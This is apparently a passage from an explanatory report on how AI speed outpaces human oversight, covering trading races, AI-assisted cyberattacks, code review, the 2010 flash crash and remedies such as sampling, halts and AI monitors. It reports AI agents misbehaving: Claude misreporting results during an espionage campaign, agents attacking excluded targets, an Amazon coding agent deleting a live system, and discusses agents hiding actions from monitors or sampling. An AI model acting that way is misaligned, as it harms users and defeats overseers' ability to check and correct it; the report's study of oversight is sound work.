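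Ordinary market records omit failed orders, because those orders don't change the exchange's list of offers. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, used the London Stock Exchange's message records, which include failed orders and failed cancellations. They had 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in 2015, covering the 350 largest listed companies. They counted a race whenever at least two traders tried to act on the same offers at almost the same moment, and at least one succeeded and at least one failed.

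Shares in each of the 100 largest companies had an average of 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). A person takes about a quarter of a second to react to a signal, which is at least 25,000 times as long. Races made up 22% of trading volume in these shares, or 44% if messages up to 3 milliseconds apart count as racing. Six firms won 82% of the races.

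The average race was worth only about £2, and in about a fifth of races the winner would have lost money by selling a second later. The races cost about £4 for every £100,000 traded. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races in shares are worth about $5 billion a year worldwide, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, though the estimate extrapolates from nine weeks of British data. They think ordinary savers need not worry about the cost, but large investors would notice if the races ended, because trading immediately would cost them 17% less.

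The fastest firm wins these races almost by definition, but the exchange's rules make winning profitable. Even if every firm were equally fast, the exchange would have to process one message first, and its sender would profit. The rules were written for human traders, who never competed over microseconds. Under a proposed alternative, frequent batch auctions, the exchange would collect orders for a short interval and process them together, so traders would compete on price instead. This change could remove the advantage of speed without slowing any computers, but the firms that win most of the races have good reason to oppose it.

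Trading programs support Gwern's point that a fast opponent can win without being clever. They are weaker evidence about general AI because they react to price changes with simple rules, which some firms build directly into hardware. At 750 tokens a second, a language model takes 1.3 milliseconds to write one token. That is more than 100 times the usual winning margin in a trading race, so the model would be too slow to win these races. Trading firms have more use for language models in slower work such as research and programming, where a wrong answer can cost more than a late one. Aquilina and colleagues suggest that skilled staff may be the most important thing firms pay for in the race for speed.

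### Attackers and defenders

A software company usually releases a patch when it announces a flaw in its product. Attackers then try to exploit the flaw before users install the patch.

In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, against about 30 companies and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attackers tricked its coding tool, Claude Code, into doing 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the key steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person reviewed the results in two to ten minutes. At ten minutes of review for every four hours of work, one person could supervise 24 such operations at once. So the attackers probably gained more from running many copies with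 little human labour than from reaching any one target sooner.

Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. The sustained activity also eventually exposed them. Anthropic first described an attack speed of "thousands of requests per second", but corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second. The corrected rate is hundreds of times lower, though still too fast for a human hacker to match. Anthropic could see only how the attackers used Claude, and nobody knows how a human team would have done against the same targets.

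The security firm GreyNoise watched an attacker use hundreds of AI agents, running on a DeepSeek model, to exploit flaws in print-management software. The software's maker had published a security advisory on 27 August 2026. The attacker started work on 31 August, broke into the first victim's system just under four hours later, and launched the full campaign the next morning. The agents broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds, 78 in the first hour and at least 395 in total. They also attacked organisations in several countries that the attacker had tried to exclude. An organisation that had installed the patch within four days of the advisory would have been safe, however quickly the agents worked.

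Other figures suggest that defenders often have less than four days. In *Attackers weaponise public research within minutes*, Lagonsin (2026) reports findings from CrowdStrike, which sells protection against cyberattacks. When someone had published code showing how to exploit a flaw, attackers used the flaw within 48 hours in 91% of cases. The sample probably consists of flaws that attackers eventually used, since they ignore most published flaws.

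Defenders usually take weeks to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit. CPO Magazine reports that in Verizon's data for the year to October 2025, organisations patched only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of those known to be exploited. The median time to patch was 43 days, up from 32 the year before, while the number of critical flaws to patch had risen by half. The credit-rating firm Moody's found an even longer delay, according to *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026).

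| What was timed | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| From published demonstration code to the first attack, fastest case | 35 minutes | CrowdStrike, reported by Lagonsin |
| From starting work to the first victim, print-software campaign | Just under 4 hours | GreyNoise |
| From the security advisory to the first victim, same campaign | 4 days | GreyNoise |
| Median time to patch, year to October 2025 | 43 days | Verizon, reported by CPO Magazine |
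| Median time to patch known exploited flaws | 87 days | Moody's, reported by Poireault |

The figures cover different flaws and organisations, but they can illustrate how much extra speed helps each side. If an organisation takes 87 days to patch and attackers need 48 hours, it is exposed for 85 days. Cutting the attackers' time to 35 minutes adds two days of exposure, while halving the patching time removes 43. Attackers' speed matters more against an organisation that patches within three days, because faster attacks remove most of the protection that prompt patching used to give. Such an organisation is never exposed to attackers who need a week, but it is exposed for almost three days to attackers who need an hour.

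Prompt patching cannot help if attackers exploit a flaw before a patch exists. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises a year of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm. It reports that in 2025, attackers began exploiting flaws an average of seven days before the patch came out.

AI may also make it harder for open-source developers to keep flaws secret until a patch is ready, as they usually do. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy, whose agents found a way to exploit a flaw from only a rough idea of what it was. Madhavapeddy could have used the exploit well before the public patch.

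It is harder to say how much of the acceleration comes from AI. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, and blames ordinary human and organisational failures for the vast majority of successful intrusions. Some criminal groups break into networks and hand them over to others, and Mandiant's median time for this fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The drop is explained by a change in method rather than by machine speed, since the groups that break in now increasingly install the others' tools as they do so, which leaves almost nothing to hand over. By September 2026 there was stronger evidence that AI was having an effect. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded from statistics on disclosed and exploited flaws that AI was measurably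 changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

Defenders benefit from the same technology. Developers can use AI to search new code for flaws before attackers have seen it. Anthropic's investigators used Claude extensively to analyse data from the espionage campaign. When one of its systems fails, OpenAI uses its Ultrafast service to read logs and help prepare a fix, though its engineers still decide what to deploy. Organisations detected 52% of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025 before outsiders told them, up from 43% the year before, though Kutscher does not attribute this to AI. But the median time an intruder went undetected rose from 11 days to 14.

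A break-in does not always lead to serious damage. In the print-software campaign, the attacker gained full control of the network at only 12 of the 395 organisations. GreyNoise concludes that ordinary security measures still help, but the attacker had not followed up on every break-in, so those measures don't fully explain the low number. Where the attacker did gain full control, it took between 5 and 144 minutes, so a security team that reads its alerts the next morning would be too late to prevent it. Dick O'Brien of the security company Symantec therefore wants organisations to assume that attackers will exploit their flaws and to prepare to limit the damage, according to Coker (2026), in *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era*.

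### Much more code, a few more releases

Few software projects are races in this sense. A new version of a program has to go through several stages before release, and AI has sped up some of them much more than others.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The three kinds of tool were autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that work alone until they finish a task. Developers who used all three made 180% more commits (saved sets of related changes) but published only 30% more releases, the packaged versions people can install.

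The table shows how the gain shrinks from stage to stage. A value of 1 means no change. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review.

| Stage | All AI tools | Autocomplete alone | Autocomplete, predicted by the formula below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 | 3.28 | (starting point) |
| Files changed | 3.9 | 1.51 | 1.54 |
| Commits | 2.8 | 1.36 | 1.30 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 | 1.11 | 1.19 |
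| Projects worked on | 1.5 | 1.14 | 1.13 |
| Releases | 1.3 | 1.10 | 1.09 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human work. If the previous stage's output grows by a factor of *x* and the amount of human work stays the same, this stage's output grows by a factor of

(0.75*x*<sup>−3</sup> + 0.25)<sup>−1/3</sup>

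The exponent −3 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, so extra code is a poor substitute for human work such as reviewing. Even if *x* is infinite, the next stage's output grows by a factor of only 1.59. After all five stages, an unlimited supply of code would increase releases by about 9.5%, barely more than the 9% the formula predicts for autocomplete. Demirer and colleagues chose the values 0.75 and 0.25 to fit the autocomplete results, so the close match to those results doesn't prove the model right. They call the model highly stylised.

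Agents do better than the formula predicts, because they also help with later stages. Agents that work alongside a developer increased releases by 20%, twice as much as autocomplete did. Agents that work alone submit their own pull requests, which rose by 72%, while their commits added only 34%. The human bottleneck has therefore moved closer to the finished product, and better tools may move it further.

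Comparing 180% with 30% slightly exaggerates the loss. Agents that work alone cannot publish releases, so the 30% reflects only the other two kinds of tool, which together raised commits by about 140%. Some of the increase in commits may also come from developers adopting new tools just before busy periods. When Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on Docker, a popular programming tool without AI, commits rose by 23%. The study covers public projects and tools used up to the end of 2025, so it leaves out the stronger models of 2026 and most software companies write for their own use.

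A developer could well build an app 100 times as fast and still gain nothing if nobody wants it. Demirer told MIT Sloan that developers report doing in minutes what used to take a day. Demirer and colleagues looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps has risen overall since mid-2025, but the total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four. A growing share of new apps fail to attract even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them.

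### Selling speed as an advantage

OpenAI announced its Ultrafast service as "turning speed into a competitive advantage". Most of its examples are tasks where a slow response would come too late, such as answering a shopper's question before they abandon a purchase or assessing a bank transaction while market conditions are still changing. The customers OpenAI selected for the preview included Jane Street, a large trading firm, but the employee OpenAI quotes praises the service for helping developers work with more focus, not for winning trades.

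How much a company loses without access depends on how much speed matters in its work. If a customer asks two travel agents for a quote and books with whichever replies first, an agent who replies half a minute sooner gets the sale. A tax adviser with a week to prepare a return gains almost nothing by finishing two hours earlier.

Speed can be an advantage in research even without a prize for being first. OpenAI says its researchers commonly ran a batch of experiments overnight and reviewed the results in the morning, but can now go through several rounds in a working day. If each round improves the next, a rival limited to one round a day falls further behind every week. OpenAI gives no measurements of this effect, and it applies only to short experiments.

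If every competitor can eventually buy the same speed, they will all keep paying for it without gaining a lasting lead. This resembles the arms race in trading, where firms spend heavily to stay microseconds ahead of one another. One difference is that customers benefit from faster answers, whereas hardly anyone benefits when a share price adjusts ten microseconds sooner.

Unequal access could also matter between states. Fast services need scarce chips, and the companies that run them, or the governments that regulate those companies, can decide who gets access first. A country with early access might find flaws in its own or an adversary's software sooner. But the attacker in the print-software campaign did not need an American model or, as far as anyone knows, an unusually fast one. A model 14 times as fast adds little against defenders who take weeks to install a patch. It would add more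 in a conflict where both sides had automated their responses and the slower one had only minutes to react. This is conjecture, since nobody has published a measurement of how much fast access helps a state.

### Do institutions set the pace?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI can spread through the economy only as fast as people, organisations and institutions can change. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the slower work of turning those methods into useful products and the still slower work of adopting the products. Their main historical example is electricity. Factory owners gained little from simply replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after owners redesigned whole factories around electric power. In fields such as medicine, where errors can do serious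 harm, testing and regulation slow adoption further.

Patching delays fit this view. The patch already exists, and installing it is usually a small technical job, yet organisations take weeks because they have to find the affected machines, test the change and agree on a time to interrupt the service. A model that wrote the patch in one second instead of one day would shorten a 43-day delay by about 2%.

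Critics reply that the slow organisations may not set the pace. A new company that builds its work around AI has no old procedures to change, and it can take customers from established firms while they are still deciding what to allow. The economy could then change without the established firms adapting, because they would shrink. Competition between states could also weaken outside rules. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the United States and China each create special economic zones where robot factories can expand without the usual red tape. Electronic trading shows that competition can transform an industry, though even there it took most of two decades.

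But a newcomer can avoid only some of the delays. It can do without an established company's internal committees, yet it still has to satisfy regulators, courts and customers, and it may lose the business if it cuts corners. In 2023, California suspended the driverless-taxi permits of Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service the following year. Criminals are the clearest case of competitors who bypass institutions because, unlike most lawful businesses, they can ignore the rules and keep going even if they fail against most of their targets.

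The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much of the delay in each industry comes from inside the company. A drug company run mostly by AI could replace a month of internal meetings with an hour of computation, but it would still have to test the drug on patients and wait for the results. A software company could drop human review and release code as fast as its agents wrote it, if its customers would tolerate the errors. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is much stronger for the drug company, unless a government that fears falling behind its rivals decides to shorten the trials.

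## Human oversight of faster systems

GPT-5.6 Sol writes about 16 million words in eight hours at its top speed of 750 tokens a second. A person reading at the average speed of 238 words a minute would need about 142 eight-hour days to read them. Even at the model's standard speed of about 54 tokens a second, eight hours of output would take ten such days to read.

Supervisors rarely need to read everything a model writes. Much of it is reasoning that leads nowhere or drafts that nobody uses, and a manager can run a department without reading every email the staff send. Supervisors do need to catch harmful actions in time, and how much time they have depends on whether they are approving an action beforehand, stopping one under way or auditing it later.

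### Approving, stopping and auditing

Requiring a person to approve each action can prevent harm, but the system has to wait for each decision. Suppose an agent proposes an action every ten seconds and a person needs a minute to judge each one. In eight hours the agent proposes 2,880 actions and the person judges 480. Either the agent slows to a sixth of its speed or 2,400 actions go ahead unexamined. A person under pressure to keep up may instead approve each action after a ten-second glance. The records will then show that a person approved every action, even though such quick reviews prevent little harm.

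To stop an action under way, people have to notice a problem, understand it and intervene before the damage becomes serious. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute, so a ten-minute discussion of the problem would have cost about $100 million. Stopping a fault doesn't always repair the damage. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike withdrew a faulty update within 80 minutes, but the update had already crashed 8.5 million computers, many of which people had to fix by hand.

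*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) uses both accidents to criticise a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims, partly because it lacked the stealth of the most skilled people. The reviewers replied that severe harm doesn't require stealth, since at Knight and CrowdStrike one change that passed ordinary checks was enough. They also warned that relying too much on AI could gradually weaken a company's safeguards and leave openings for a later model, but they did not measure how far this had happened at Google.

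An audit has no fixed deadline, but it can only prevent the next accident, and it may come too late even for that. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months on DeepMind's safety case, and Google had released Gemini 3 Pro by the time they published in April 2026. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) report in *Who Can Say No?* that OpenAI engineers saw unauthorised traffic from AI agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. They propose that AI companies publish both the time they take to build a system and the time they take to check it.

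Some oversight can be slow and still work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes correcting single outputs in real time from looking for patterns over days or weeks and then retraining or redesigning the system. The slower method can show a hospital that a diagnostic tool is getting worse, though too late for some patients. At either pace, the supervisor needs enough understanding to see that something is wrong and enough power to change it. Gaube and colleagues warn that a supervisor who lacks either may be responsible for a system without being able to prevent harm.

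### Code review at one company

Some of the best evidence on approval comes from software development, where a second developer traditionally reviews each change before it joins the main program. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer told them to use AI to double the number of pull requests each completed. They had a year to reach this target and did so in ten months.

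| | Early in the study | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 310 |
| People reviewing them (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 150 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

At one company, the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its starting level, and the share with no human review rose from 11% to about 32%, so about nine times as many went unreviewed. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many as before without comment. People also took about 20% longer to finish reviewing AI-written changes than other changes of the same size. The company kept up because people reviewed a smaller share of the code, and it eventually let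 AI tools approve some changes automatically.

The code did not get visibly worse. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. Perhaps human reviewers had been catching few serious faults, or AI reviewers caught them just as well. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects and are a poor guide to how hard the code will be to maintain. The company may also have labelled safer changes as AI-written more often. Review also teaches developers how their colleagues' code works, which these measures don't capture. A team that stops reading its own code may not notice it has lost this knowledge until something breaks and nobody knows where to look for the cause.

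AI companies face the same pressure in the code they use to build new models. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code with fewer human review comments per line. This is a crude measure, since a reviewer may have nothing to say about good code. But Bodkin and colleagues also quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They argue that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before any of it becomes too difficult for experts to understand.

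### Why supervisors miss mistakes

Human overseers are limited by reading time, and they also get worse at noticing faults the longer they watch for them. Norman Mackworth studied this in the 1940s, after radar operators missed submarines late in their shifts. He asked people to watch a clock hand for two hours and report the occasional jump of two steps instead of one. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that.

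Rare faults are especially easy to miss. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. As an AI system improves and its mistakes become rarer, its supervisors therefore become more likely to overlook each one. The total number they overlook can still fall, because there are fewer to find.

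People also tend to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for themselves, which psychologists call automation bias. In an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999), students monitored gauges in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that usually pointed out problems but sometimes missed them. When the aid missed a problem, the students using it noticed 59% of the problems, while students without one noticed 97%, even though the gauges were correct for both groups. In an earlier experiment cited by Bodkin and colleagues, Mosier and colleagues found that people check more and show less of this bias when they feel accountable for their decisions.

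Taking control back from a machine also takes time. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) timed 26 drivers in a simulated self-driving car that prompted them to take over when there was no emergency. The median was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who had been watching the road and about 6 seconds for those who had been reading, and the slowest needed more than 20. In 4.6 seconds, a model running at 750 tokens a second writes about 2,600 words. A person who takes over from a software agent may have to reconstruct hours of its work, while a driver can look up and see at once where the car is.

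Supervising AI can be as tedious as the simple tasks in these experiments, even though reading a contract or a program is more absorbing than watching a clock. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check the marks that an AI system had given to 82 test answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every mark and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the kinds of mistake the system was prone to, or to concentrate on borderline cases. Faas and colleagues did not study how many wrong marks the participants caught.

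Supervisors may also lose the skills they need. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation leaves people with the hardest cases while depriving them of the practice they need to handle them. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI help understood it less well than others and were worse at debugging. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists in AI and security for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), and concluded that people review an agent's work less critically as it proves useful and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to delegate.

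### The flash crash of May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered in 36 minutes. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down about 9%. The crash is the best-documented case of automated systems interacting too quickly for people to follow. The timeline below uses Eastern time and relies mainly on the official investigation, which *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues) quotes at length, and on FOW's summary, *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

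| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The price of the futures fell about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, many of them with one another, but added only about 200 to their holdings |
| 2:45:28 | Standing offers to buy had fallen below 1% of their level that morning, and the exchange's computers paused trading in the futures |
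| 2:45:33 | Trading resumed, and the price steadied and then began to rise |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | In the stock market, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 |
| 3:08 | The futures and most shares were back near their earlier prices |

The mutual fund company had set its program to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) describes a loop in which the first sales raised the trading volume, which made the program sell faster. For example, if traders pass the same 1,000 contracts around ten times, the volume is 10,000 and the program sells 900 contracts instead of 90. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause.

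Kirilenko and colleagues examined records of every account and found that, as prices fell, high-frequency traders' buying and selling followed prices in much the same way as on the three days before. These traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed an order for 75,000. Shortly before the pause, they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts, and the price fell further. The fast traders therefore did not start the crash, but their usual strategy made it worse in unusual conditions. In *Crash Cart* (2010), Bart Chilton, a member of the futures regulator, pointed to bad economic news from Europe and a shortage of buyers as well as the selling program.

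The pause lasted five seconds, long enough for a person to read about 20 words. The exchange's computers triggered it when a chain of automatic orders threatened to move the price beyond a fixed range. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The market then reopened with an auction, as it did each morning. The pause probably worked mainly by interrupting the chain and letting offers to buy build up, because few people could have made a considered decision in five seconds. People had used their judgement earlier, when the exchange chose the range and the length of the pause. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the main strength of such rules is that people write them while they are calm.

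Longer halts do give people time to think. During the crash, most firms' trading systems stopped automatically when they reached preset risk limits, but some high-frequency firms kept trading because their programs still predicted a profit, according to *Heterogenous criticality in high frequency finance* (2021). Market-wide circuit breakers, which stop all share trading after a large fall, already existed but were not triggered that day, according to Kiplinger's *Lessons from the May 6 Flash Crash*. Regulators later lowered the thresholds. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 now normally stops trading for 15 minutes, which happened four times in March 2020. The futures exchange also still uses very short automatic pauses. Interactive Brokers reports that several occurred on 9 April 2025, after a tariff announcement caused sudden price movements.

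A badly designed halt can make matters worse. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused share trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Traders who feared the market would close before they could sell had a reason to sell sooner. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and the regulator suspended the rule.

Explaining the crash took much longer than stopping it. According to the list of reports in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, American regulators published preliminary findings after 12 days and their full findings on 30 September, almost five months after the crash. In 2015, American prosecutors charged a trader in London with market manipulation that they said had contributed to the crash. Researchers still disagree about how much his trading contributed.

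### Where the comparison with AI fails

A stock exchange can halt trading automatically because it tracks prices. Many harms an AI agent might cause have no equivalent measure. An agent that copies confidential files may produce the same amount of network traffic as one making a backup, and faulty research may look like good research. A company can limit the money an agent spends, the files it deletes or the messages it sends, but such limits don't catch harms that nobody thought to measure.

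The exchange also controls the place where trading happens, so it can halt all trading there with one decision. AI agents, by contrast, run on many companies' computers and act through thousands of services. A developer can switch off its own model, but not copies of an open model that other people run. Most investors can manage without trading for 15 minutes, but halting an AI system can be dangerous if hospitals or power companies depend on it.

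After the flash crash, the exchanges could undo some of the damage by cancelling trades made at prices 60% or more away from normal. Nobody can undo the publication of a stolen medical record or the firing of a missile. The selling program also followed a simple rule and could not plan around the pause. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a warning from a United Nations scientific panel that safeguards designed today may fail once AI systems can understand them. The flash crash is thus good evidence that preset limits can interrupt a runaway interaction between simple programs, but much weaker evidence that they would work on a capable system with a reason to avoid them.

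### Competition and the "flash war"

Competition can take away time for judgement even when everyone would prefer to keep it. Suppose two companies each need a week to build an update and a week to check it. If one stops checking, it can release updates twice as often, and the other may feel forced to do the same. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that each AI company can slow itself down but cannot slow the others. Targets can have the same effect inside a company. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the official success measure counted completed pull requests and did not record whether anyone had read them.

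The defence analyst Paul Scharre applied this argument to weapons in *Army of None* (2018). A country whose weapons respond automatically can act before one that waits for human approval, so its rivals have a reason to automate as well. Because rival countries keep their software secret, nobody can test beforehand how the opposing systems will interact. A malfunction or misread signal might then lead one system to fire and another to fire back before any commander understands what is happening. Scharre called this a "flash war", after the flash crash, and noted that war has no equivalent of an exchange operator who could impose a pause on both sides.

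One objection is that most warfare is slow. Ships and soldiers take hours or days to move, so political leaders would usually have time to stop a clash from growing. Machine speed matters mainly in missile defence, electronic warfare and cyberattack. Another objection is that commanders have good reason to avoid weapons that could start a war without their orders. A trading firm may accept a small risk of a large loss in return for steady profits, but few governments would risk a war to save a few seconds. Automatic defences could also give leaders more time. A president who trusts the defences to stop an incoming missile has less reason to retaliate before finding out who launched it.

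These objections make an accidental large-scale war less likely than the name suggests, but they do less to rule out short clashes. Militaries already use automatic defences against missiles because people react too slowly, and a human supervisor doesn't always prevent mistakes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries supervised by human crews shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The crews had only seconds to question what their screens showed. No flash war has happened, so the argument rests on accidents like these and on the comparison with markets. It is strongest where opposing automatic systems operate close together and where leaders would find it hard to back down after the first exchange of fire.

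Diplomats have discussed the problem using the term "meaningful human control". According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced the term in a 2013 report on British weapons, and diplomats at United Nations talks took it up within a year. Governments broadly accept the ideal but have not agreed on a definition. One definition that Liu and Xu cite requires people to have enough time to make an informed choice. By that standard, a person with three seconds to veto an automatic attack has little meaningful control.

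### Remedies for the mismatch in speed

Companies can reduce how much people have to check, help them check it, or slow the system down, each of which saves human time by relying on something other than human review.

Sampling means checking a small part of the output and judging the rest by it. One person reading for eight hours could cover about 0.7% of what Sol writes in the same time at full speed. If a fraction *p* of the items are faulty and a supervisor checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one fault is

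1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

The first three rows below come from Bodkin and colleagues, and the last two apply the same formula to rarer faults.

| Share of items with a fault | Checks for a 50% chance of finding one | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 90 |
| 0.1% | About 690 | About 4,600 |
| 0.01% | About 6,900 | About 46,000 |

Sampling can thus reveal frequent mistakes with little effort, but it is a poor way to find one disastrous action among 10,000. The formula also assumes that the supervisor recognises every fault and that faults occur independently. A supervisor who relies on sampling has to trust that the system behaves the same way whether or not its actions will be checked.

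Bodkin and colleagues want to use sampling to test people as well as code. In their proposed comprehension audits, independent auditors choose a piece of AI research and question the people responsible for it, who have to explain it without AI help. If they can't, the company may not release anything that depends on the work until they can. No one has to read all the code, but the auditors have to tell real understanding from a rehearsed answer. Bodkin and colleagues knew of no AI company that already had such a requirement.

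Summaries save even more reading. A person can read a 2,000-word summary of Sol's 16 million words in less than nine minutes, but it leaves out more than 99.9% of the text. The reader has to trust that whatever wrote the summary recognised what was important and described it honestly. Developers already rely on AI in this way. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of respondents had used AI to understand changes or guide their review, and 25% had used it to decide which changes deserved most attention. Many also check what the AI tells them. One developer described tracing an AI comment back to the relevant line of code and forming an independent opinion. Summaries are therefore safer when they link to their evidence, although the links can't help a reader notice what was left out.

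AI monitors can keep up with the volume, because models read much faster than they write. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI tools reviewed most of the code without an obvious increase in reversals. Handling the monitors' warnings is harder. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, one of which is harmful, and a monitor catches 95% of harmful actions while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. The monitor will raise about 100 false alarms a day. At five minutes each, a person would need more than eight hours to investigate them, and the one real warning would be as easy to overlook as the rare tools in Wolfe's images. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce the work to under an hour.

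Relying on an AI monitor also means trusting that it doesn't share the weaknesses of the system it watches. Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so a monitor built on a different model is more likely to notice them. Even a different model may share some of these mistakes, since developers often train their models on similar text. Supervisors can test a monitor by planting known faults and counting how many it reports. This only tests for faults that somebody thought to plant, and an agent that deliberately hides its actions may do something the test didn't include.

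Making a system act more slowly gives people more time to oversee it, but the company loses some of the speed it bought the system for. The company can often limit what an agent does without limiting how fast it works through a problem. An agent might write and test a hundred versions of a program in an hour but install only one a day. Limits on total damage can work even when nobody is watching. If Knight Capital's system had stopped itself after losing $10 million, the fault would have lasted about a minute instead of 45. Such limits depend on somebody choosing them well and on people using the time they gain. In a competitive market, companies may also need to trust that rivals will observe the same limits.

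Requiring human approval only for irreversible actions can save nearly as much time as requiring none. If an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and a person needs two minutes to judge each, reviewing them all would take 67 hours. If only ten are irreversible, reviewing those would take 20 minutes, and the person would have a better chance of staying alert. Liu and Xu similarly recommend dividing actions by risk, with full autonomy for routine work, supervision for moderate risks and a human decision for the most dangerous actions. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control over irreversible decisions is meaningless unless somebody can prevent them beforehand.

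People must now trust the sorting, because a mistake there lets a dangerous action through without anyone seeing it. Bollinger and colleagues describe a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business that was given a routine bug to fix in December 2025. It decided that the most efficient solution was to delete and rebuild the live system, which caused a 13-hour outage. Engineers could restore the service, so a rule that covered only irreversible actions might have let the agent go ahead. A better rule would also cover actions that are expensive or slow to undo. Even then, an agent can do serious damage through many small steps that each look harmless. For example, it might send slightly wrong invoices to a thousand customers. If each invoice took a minute to correct, the company would need two working days to correct them all.
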